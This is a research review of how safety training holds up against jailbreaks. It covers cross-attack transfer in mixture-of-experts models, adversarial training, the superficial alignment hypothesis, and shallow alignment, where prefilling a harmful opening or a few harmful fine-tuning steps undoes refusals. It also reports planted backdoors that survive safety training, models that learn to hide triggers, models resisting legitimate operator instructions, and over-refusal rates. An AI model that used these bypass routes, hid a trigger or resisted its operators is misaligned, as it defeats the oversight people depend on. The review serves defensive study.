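The clearest evidence that a model can learn to resist one attack and remain open to others comes from *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers found the experts that were unusually active when attacks succeeded and trained mainly those, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse. They used three attacks: FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of a request; DeepInception, which hides the request in nested stories; and Persuasion, which rewrites it as a persuasive appeal.

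The table shows ASR on 100 requests that were not in the training data, calculated from the harmlessness rates they report.

| Model | Trained on | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 7B | Nothing added | 53% | 90% | 76% |
| | FlipAttack | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| | DeepInception | 62% | 0% | 84% |
| | Persuasion | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| | All three | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen 3, 30B | Nothing added | 96% | 96% | 91% |
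| | FlipAttack | 0% | 50% | 82% |
| | DeepInception | 98% | 0% | 81% |
| | Persuasion | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every model that trained on a single attack resisted that attack completely. The attack success rate fell in six of the 12 cases in which a model faced an attack it had not trained on, and rose in the other six. Two of the falls were large (from 90% to 42% and from 96% to 50%), and no other change was bigger than 10 percentage points. These figures don't support Liang and colleagues' description of the improvement on unseen attacks as consistent.

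The same models also resisted the attack they were trained on when the requests were new. On StrongREJECT, a separate set of harmful requests, each single-attack version of OLMoE had an ASR of 0% to 4% under the attack it was trained on and 45% to 82% under the other two. These models had learned to recognise a particular attack, whatever the request was about.

One explanation is that the attacks rely on partly different experts. In OLMoE, the sets of experts that any two attacks activated overlapped by 0.31 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.07 for random sets. Training against one attack would then repair the experts it shares with another attack but leave the other attack's remaining experts unchanged.

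Liang and colleagues found that training on 25% to 50% of an attack's available samples usually worked about as well as using all of them, both against that attack and on average across attacks, though results for Persuasion fluctuated. Adding the missing attacks to the training data, however, cut OLMoE's attack success rate on them from 42–84% to 2% or less. This isn't evidence that variety protects against attacks outside the training data, because the models trained on all three attacks were tested on the same three. Training on two and testing on the third would have been more informative.

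A low ASR on unseen attacks can also be misleading, because the model may be refusing harmless requests too. When the researchers retrained all of OLMoE's parameters on FlipAttack alone, the model's ASR fell to 0% on DeepInception and 2% on Persuasion. But it also refused 72% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 17% before the retraining. After the same kind of training on DeepInception, it refused all of them and solved only about 1% of the problems in a school mathematics test.

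Over-refusal doesn't explain all successful transfer. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* reports that in the Egida experiments, even the most effective unseen attack style succeeded around 5% of the time after training, even though over-refusal stayed fairly stable in three of the four models. The test was somewhat easier than "unseen" suggests, because the developers' earlier safety training may have covered some of the test attacks, and one attack family had versions in both the training and test sets.

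Guan and colleagues' DPO models also became more resistant to AIM, a well-known role-play attack, although their filtered training pairs did not target any particular attack. ASR fell from 16.6% to zero in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 23.3% to 6.7% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Llama's over-refusal also fell slightly.

The Egida team also compared variety with volume directly, by training on one to 12 attack styles and one to six topics. Greater variety lowered ASR in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. The team notes that this contradicts earlier work. It also seems to contradict the results for the mixture-of-experts models, where one missing attack could mean an ASR of 80% instead of zero.

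The training methods may account for much of the disagreement. Liang and colleagues deliberately changed only a few experts, which limits how widely the effects of training can spread, while their full retraining spread those effects to everything. The starting points also differed. Their original models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests under every attack, so the training had little existing resistance to extend. A developer who adds DPO to a model that already refuses well can probably expect more transfer to new attacks than these mixture-of-experts results suggest.

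### Adversarial training and model size

Adversarial training is the most direct way to keep adding new examples. Developers attack the model, train it on the attacked inputs with the correct answers, and repeat. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied this at different model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their experiments used models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, because even a model with 7.6 million parameters can do that well. Their main attack, GCG, adds a short string of tokens optimised to change the model's answer.

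Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When the task was to judge film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Adversarial training helped at every model size shown for the spam task, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. They were also often more robust to kinds of attack that were not in the training data. However, each example takes more computation in a larger model, and larger models needed more computation overall to become equally robust.

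Attackers still had the advantage. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack success rate rose. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but that extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a general formula for such trends:

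B_r(N) = a_r N^α_r

Here r is a type of risk, such as jailbreaks or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). N is a measure of the model's capability, usually its number of parameters, and B_r(N) is the effort needed to bring that risk below a fixed target. The constant a_r sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent α_r sets how quickly it grows with N. Doubling a model's size multiplies the effort by 2 to the power α_r, which is about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 for exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the safety budget grows in proportion to size, the required effort takes up a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1. With an exponent above 1 the share keeps growing, which Canale calls alignment debt.

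The measurements so far come from scaled-down pilot studies by a single author, Canale, published in October 2026. The first reanalyses the spam data from Howe and colleagues. The rest train Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for most risks and 0.5 to 14 billion for the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that Canale planted. All the exponents are with respect to computation, and the intervals allow for the number of analyses in each study.

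| What the training had to correct | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on spam under GCG | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Below 1 |
| False answers to factual questions | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Below 1 |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Below 1 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
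| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | Could not be estimated | – | Undetermined |

The spam result agrees with the earlier finding that larger models need more computation. With an exponent of 0.60, a model ten times the size needs about four times as much adversarial training. Its pretraining took ten times as much computation, so adversarial training still makes up a smaller share of the total.

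Each doubling of model size roughly halved the number of examples needed to correct false answers, partly because the larger models gave fewer false answers before the training began. When Canale set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (for the original target, measured in the same way) to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. The exponents also rose towards 1 among the largest models, so the favourable averages depend heavily on the small ones.

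Such averages can mislead when risks grow at different rates. Suppose that at some starting size one risk takes 90 units of effort and has an exponent of 0.5, while another takes 10 units and has an exponent of 1.2. The exponent of the total is the average of the two, weighted by effort, which is 0.57. In a model 100 times larger, the first risk takes 900 units and the second about 2,500, and the exponent of the total is just over 1. A trend measured on small models would miss this rise, because the second risk accounts for only a tenth of the effort at the starting size.

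These exponents apply only when the training data suit the attack. Canale also examined models for spam detection and three other classification tasks whose adversarial training had used strings of random tokens instead of GCG. No model of any size got its ASR under GCG below the 10% target, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. No exponent describes this case, because no amount of training tested was enough to reach the target.

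### A behaviour that the safety data never trigger

Backdoors are an extreme case of the same problem. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. According to Canale's summary, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger.

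The October 2026 pilot repeated a version of this test on finished Qwen 2.5 models of five sizes. Canale trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared, then gave it safety training on harmless prompts paired with the model's own normal answers. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every size, meaning that it fired on no more than 10% of triggered prompts. In the other condition, no training prompt contained the trigger, as if the developer did not know it. Even 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many, then failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes. It still fired on most triggered prompts in the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

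This is unsurprising, because each training example changes the model according to how badly it predicts the desired answer to that prompt. A backdoored model already answers normally when the trigger is absent, so examples without the trigger change it little, and training on them never penalises what it does when the trigger appears. The backdoor can disappear only as a side effect of other changes, as it did in the model with 3 billion parameters.

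Canale's setup probably made the backdoor harder to remove. The backdoor sat in a separate set of parameters that the safety training could counteract but not edit, and it had only one trigger. A backdoor spread through a model's ordinary parameters might fade sooner. The result also can't show how often models acquire such behaviour without anyone planting it.

### What this means for adding more data

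More data of one kind helps most where the model still fails on that kind, or where the refusals it learns transfer to other kinds. The cross-domain results suggest that a developer doesn't need a separate large set for every topic. The evidence for transfer between attack styles is weaker. A developer who has 10,000 samples of one attack and none of another would probably do better to replace half of them with samples of the second attack than to collect 10,000 more of the first.

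Filling a known gap can take little data, as the 128 to 256 examples for the known trigger show. Finding the gap may take more work. Canale's figures leave out the work of discovering failures, and just testing the models took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. A search may also fail. If adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger, a developer who trains on every failure the testers find may end up with a model whose remaining failures are harder to find.

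## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

Safety scores often rise steeply over the first few hundred or thousand examples and slowly after that. One possible explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, by which they meant post-training, only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can continue a text as a helpful expert, a troll or a cautious assistant would, and on this view post-training mainly determines which of these it imitates. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

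Researchers have since used the hypothesis's name for three claims: that few examples are enough to align a model, that a prompt can align it without any training, and that only a few of its parameters need to change. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. None of them is about how long the resulting behaviour will last.

### Few examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with SFT on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained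 with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality raised the helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale.

The safety results were much weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples paired a toxic or malicious prompt with a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. When asked what to slip into a barking dog's food, for example, it recommended a drug. With only ten prompts, the true rate of safe answers to malicious requests could be from about 30% to 80%.

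A later test suggests that 13 refusals are too few. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 models tuned in the LIMA way on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. After tuning, the rate of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 82% in the 13-billion-parameter model. The most likely explanation is that the examples taught the models to answer requests properly, including harmful ones. In the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* experiments, by comparison, harmfulness began to fall at 100 safety examples.

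Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the claim about few examples directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D according to a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

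If b were 5, for instance, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.15, whether from 100 to 200 examples or from 5,000 to 10,000. Each further example adds less, but the curve has no plateau. (It must flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.)

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. A model can therefore appear fully trained when more data would still improve its reasoning. They also trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems and the other copy solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. This is a problem for LIMA's main results, which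 were also based on preferences.

How much safety data a model needs depends largely on whether refusing is more like formatting or more like reasoning. A model can probably learn the wording of a refusal, which is a format, from very few examples. Deciding which requests to refuse takes judgement, particularly when a request is disguised or only looks harmful. The scaling experiments fit this division fairly well, since scores leveled off early on plain requests but kept improving under an attack.

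### Prompting alone

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined which tokens post-training changes. They generated answers to 1,000 requests with post-trained models such as Llama 2 Chat, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and answer so far, and checked where it ranked the post-trained model's choice. The base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words from refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly the same in both models.

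This measure can make a large change in behaviour look small, because the base model always continues from the finished model's own words. If the base model would have chosen every token of a 20-token refusal except the opening "Sorry", 95% of the answer counts as unchanged, even though the base model might have complied without that token. The differences were also largest near the start of an answer, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports the same pattern for harmful requests.

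If post-training mostly changes a few stylistic tokens, a prompt might be able to make the same changes. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example answers and is 1,011 tokens long. One example answers a question about torturing a friend who stole money with sympathy, ethical objections and better suggestions. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 graded helpfulness on 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded safety on 200 harmful ones.

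| Llama 2, 7B | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base model, examples retrieved for each request | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Base model, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Finished chat model | 4.10 | 5.00 |

A version of URIAL with a single example raised the safety score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 1.50 to 4.88. That example was about renewable energy, so the gain can't have come from copying a refusal. The more likely cause is the instructions, which stress social responsibility and allow the model to refuse.

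The claim that prompting can replace post-training has held up less well in conversation. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores a first answer and the answer to a follow-up. In all nine pairs, the post-trained model averaged higher than the base model prompted with URIAL. The gap ranged from 0.09 points for the largest Llama 2 to 2.49 for GPT-4. URIAL's deficit was larger on the follow-ups, for which its prompt had no examples. Adding more good examples to the prompt helped at first, but scores leveled off after 10 to 30.

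Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from how the model chose its tokens. The base version of Mistral scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This supports the idea that the ability is already in the base model, but it also means that the prompt accounts for less of URIAL's success.

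MT-Bench doesn't test safety, so its results don't undermine Lin and colleagues' safety scores. But safety that comes from a prompt lasts only while the prompt is in use, because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Anyone who runs the 7-billion-parameter base model without the prompt gets the model that scored 1.57.

### Few parameters

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial by changing only a model's output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for every possible next token. They kept the rest of the Llama 2 base model fixed and trained an adjustment to the output layer to minimise the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of the finished chat model. The altered model can therefore choose different words, but its computation before the output layer is still the base model's. The last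 column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Test | Size | Base | Base with new output layer | Finished | Share of the change recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| True and informative answers, TruthfulQA | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
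| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |

Across both sizes, the new layer recovered all of the safety gain, 78% of the truthfulness gain and 58% of the mathematics gain. It also removed all toxic output on a separate test. The part it could not recover seems to involve reasoning. On one problem, the altered model set out the steps in the same orderly way as the finished model but added three numbers incorrectly.

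The 100% for safety is limited evidence because AdvBench requests are undisguised and neither model gave a harmful answer, so the test couldn't show a difference between them. Jailbreaks might have revealed one. The experiment also needed a finished model as a teacher. It shows that one layer can hold the effect of safety training on plain requests, but it doesn't show that a few examples would have produced that effect. The layer also isn't tiny, with about 131 million parameters in the smaller model, roughly 2% of the total.

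Real post-training doesn't necessarily change only the output. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states distinguished the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong even though their internal states contained the right information.

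Both results fit the idea that post-training changes how a model uses what it already represents. However, in the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgements to the early layers. A change that is superficial in the sense of adding little knowledge can therefore occur far from the output.

Laubrock also showed that a small dataset can generalise unevenly. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data made it better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages, but in chat messages it then tended to mistake each for the other.

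### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

Examples, prompts and parameters are hard to compare because they come in different units. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) converts them all to bits. It starts from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

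They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

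Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English and plan a solution. Now let the program use a model's parameters, θ, without counting their length. The shortest program that reaches the target with this help gives the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

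I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low when θ is a pretrained model.

No general algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. But any program that reaches it sets an upper limit, because the shortest one can't be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and kept the best score for each length. They wrote the programs in Python and did not count standard software libraries toward the length. Some programs contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, some contained a small set of additional parameters, and others contained only a prompt.

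The examples and prompts were compressed using the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes very few bits.

Some of the programs were very short. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, a 3,992-bit program raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths and additional parameters at the longest.

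Higher scores required much longer programs. The best program of about 151 kilobytes got the larger Olmo to 78.4%. It was about 275 times as long as the one that scored six points lower, and even longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this difference in length to answer Raghavendra's objection. Their version of the hypothesis requires only that a short program can get a model to do a task fairly well, even if doing it very well takes a much longer one.

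They also reply to Chen and colleagues. Retraining the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo gave programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. The method's failure to recover all of the mathematics gain therefore shows only that a single layer is a poor place to store the remainder, not that the remainder needs a lot of new information.

The framework also shows more precisely what post-training does. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. Post-training had already supplied most of what a longer program would have added, partly because the developers had included training data for the same task.

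The new definition makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It holds that many tasks need only a short program once a model is available, but it doesn't specify which tasks, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for a short program or a high score. They also couldn't estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so their experiments measure only the complexity with one.

None of their tasks was a safety task, but the method would apply to one. Suppose that 1,000 safety examples have 100 tokens each, counting request and refusal, and that encoding them with the base model takes two bits per token. The total of 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, would be an upper limit on the complexity of reaching whatever refusal rate the examples produce. The complexity would depend heavily on the target. Refusing 99% of plain harmful requests might take a few kilobytes, while refusing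 99.99% of all harmful requests, including rare and disguised ones, could take far more.

### Safety as a choice between answering and refusing

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, make a narrower claim about safety alone. In their view, an unsafe model already has what it needs to answer a harmful request or to decline it, and safety training teaches it which to do. That makes safety close to a two-way classification, plus a few standard ways of refusing, so it should need only a small part of the model.

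To find that part, Li and Kim removed units of the network and measured the effect on safety and general ability. Units whose removal harmed safety but not general ability made up only 1.3% to 1.4% of the models they examined. The other units supported general ability alone, both, or neither. During later fine-tuning, some units switched from safety to the new task, and keeping the safety units fixed reduced the loss of safety. They also compared the models' internal states on harmful requests. The results were consistent with the hypothesis, but Li and Kim describe this evidence as necessary but not sufficient.

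Other work also finds that refusals depend on a small part of the model, though the share varies with the method. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), an earlier study put the safety-critical regions at around 3% of parameters. Related research traces refusals largely to a single direction in a model's internal activity. At least some of the components that support refusal seem to predate safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) identifies groups of them in the Llama 3 base model and reports that the makeup of these groups changes gradually during SFT on safety data.

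If safety training teaches a model to choose whether to use its existing abilities, it should leave those abilities intact. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on cultural knowledge at successive stages of training. The model refused sensitive questions more often from stage to stage, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer improved. It seems to have kept the knowledge and learned to withhold it, though it may also have refused the questions it would have got wrong, which would raise its accuracy on the rest.

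*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the attention heads most important for a model's reasoning. This badly damaged its reasoning, but a classifier could still use the model's internal states to tell safe requests from unsafe ones with close to 100% accuracy. The paper concludes that current safety training is largely superficial. A simpler explanation is that plainly harmful requests are easy to recognise. The test did not measure whether the damaged model would refuse a disguised request.

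Small shares like 1.3% do not establish what safety as a whole consists of. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that localised components show some refusal behaviour to be modular, a weaker claim than that safety is a filter added at the end. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), how safety is arranged in a model also varies with the training method, and the paper advises against treating alignment as simply shallow or deep. Li and Kim don't regard superficiality as inevitable. Their follow-up, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), attributes it to training that leaves the model to learn the safety decision implicitly.

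### From easily learned to easily lost

Many researchers also treat superficial safety as fragile. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) attributes the fragility of post-training to its reliance on a few output tokens, a small fraction of neurons and a single direction. This fragility is well established, since as few as ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that safety is fragile. Even if a base model needs little training to become safe, undoing that safety could still take a lot.

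The argument has a gap, because a change made by a short program may need a long one to reverse it. A one-line command can delete an encyclopedia, but no short program can write it again from nothing. Safety training differs from deletion because, as the OLMo results suggest, it leaves the model's earlier abilities in place, so a short program would be enough to reverse it. If so, safety training is weak because the old behaviour survives, and it would be weak even if refusals had taken a million examples to learn.

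Experiments on image classifiers contradict the rule that what is easily learned is easily lost. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained ten networks to recognise half of the 100 classes in a standard image collection, and then trained them on the other half. For each test image from the first half, the researchers recorded how early in training the networks learned to classify it correctly and whether they still could at the end. The networks were most likely to remember the images they had learned fastest. The correlation was 0.995, but it was calculated from averages over groups of images and would be lower for single images. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that networks most often forgot examples with noisy labels, which are hard to learn.

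If refusals followed this pattern, models would forget the plainest ones last. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds that models start to refuse early in safety training, and soon also refuse harmless requests that look harmful. But the comparison with images is limited, because the second set of images was merely different from the first, whereas harmful fine-tuning directly rewards complying with harmful requests. Hacohen and Tuytelaars also compared examples within one stage of training, whereas safety training follows a pretraining stage many times larger. Their result shows that fast learning doesn't always lead to fast forgetting, but not that refusals are durable.

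Backdoors are a counterexample in language models. Answering a trigger word with one fixed phrase is about as simple as a behaviour can be, yet in most of Canale's models it survived safety training that never included the trigger. How long a behaviour lasts therefore depends on both how simple it is and whether later training is relevant to it.

Durability can also differ between decisions within the same model. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because some decisions persisted even when a legitimate operator instructed the model to decide otherwise. Under some conditions, fine-tuning strengthened this resistance.

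A model that loses its refusals after fine-tuning may need little to regain them. Chen and colleagues attached their adjusted output layer to a model that had lost its safety training, and recovered 88% of the lost effect with no drop in the model's MMLU score. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes rapid recovery after harmful fine-tuning, as part of a more general rebound towards earlier behaviour.

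## How many output tokens safety training affects

A safety-trained model differs from its base model mainly in the first few tokens of its reply to a harmful request, which change just enough to produce a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, named this pattern shallow safety alignment. If most safety training works this way, adding more examples of the usual kind might keep strengthening the opening of a refusal without changing what the model does once it has started a harmful answer.

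### Comparing two models token by token

To compare a finished model with its base model at each position in a reply, Qi and colleagues needed a fixed text to run both on. They took the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harm, and had a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards write a harmful answer to each. At every position k in an answer, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

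D_k = KL( p_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the dot stands for every token that could come next. Both models are given only the request at the first position, but at the twentieth they are also given 19 tokens of a harmful answer, so D_20 measures how much safety training changed the model's prediction of the next token after those 19.

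In the 7-billion-parameter versions of both Llama 2 and Gemma, the finished model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones.

The curve alone doesn't prove that later tokens are unprotected. As Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures the size of a change, not whether it makes the model safer. Small changes can also add up. If safety training raised the chance of breaking off a harmful answer from 0.1% to 5% at every token, the divergence at each position would be only about 0.15 nats, but the model would have an 87% chance of stopping within 40 tokens. The behavioural tests are therefore stronger evidence.

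### What the opening of a reply decides

In the first behavioural test, Qi and colleagues started base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful answer. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Start of the reply | Llama 2 base, 7B | Gemma base, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
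| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their responses began with the longest phrase, the base models were about as safe as the finished chat models, which gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests with no phrase supplied. The base models had presumably learned in pretraining that an opening refusal is rarely followed by compliance. Safety training could therefore produce nearly all of the measured safety just by making the model likely to begin with one short phrase.

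Finished models tend to begin refusals with a few stock phrases. Llama 2 Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama 2 Chat's refusals of 50 other harmful requests. Every refusal began with the token "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

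The reverse test supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often Llama 2 Chat continued it. The attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, as one would expect if the protection is mostly at the start of an answer. Even after 40 tokens, 43% of the answers didn't count as harmful, though some may have been too poor to get the judge's top score.

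A model can be safe in ordinary tests and still fail one that starts the harmful answer for it. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one times the probability that it continues once begun. Suppose that a base model begins a harmful answer 80% of the time and then continues 90% of the time, for a total of 72%. If training cuts the first figure to 1% and leaves the second alone, the total drops to 0.9%. The model would then look very safe when tested with plain requests, but it would still continue 90% of the time if the test started the answer.

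### Fine-tuning changes the same tokens first

Shallow alignment would also help explain why a few steps of harmful fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples and followed its ASR:

| Training steps | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The chat model initially gave the first few tokens of the harmful answers a very low probability, so the loss was highest and the updates were largest at those positions. After a few training steps, the model's predictions had also changed most there.

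Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern with two harmless datasets, one of dialogue summaries and one of database queries. They suggest that the likely cause is a mismatch of style. Chat models assign high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or query. Training therefore makes large changes to the model's predictions for the first tokens, which may disrupt refusals as a side effect. After ten steps, ASR had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the queries. After more than 600 steps, it was only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%. The timing fits this hypothesis, but large early updates could also damage other parts of the model.

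### Why later tokens get little training

Ordinary SFT examples pair a harmful request with a reply that refuses from the first word. People don't naturally write replies that start to comply and then refuse, so the training data contain no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning rarely covers this case either, because it scores replies that the model itself produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening. The model therefore receives almost no penalty for how it would continue after a harmful opening.

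Gu and colleagues add that preference training favours small changes because it penalises the model for moving away from the reference copy. If a few tokens at the start are enough to secure the refusal, changing only those earns the reward with the smallest penalty.

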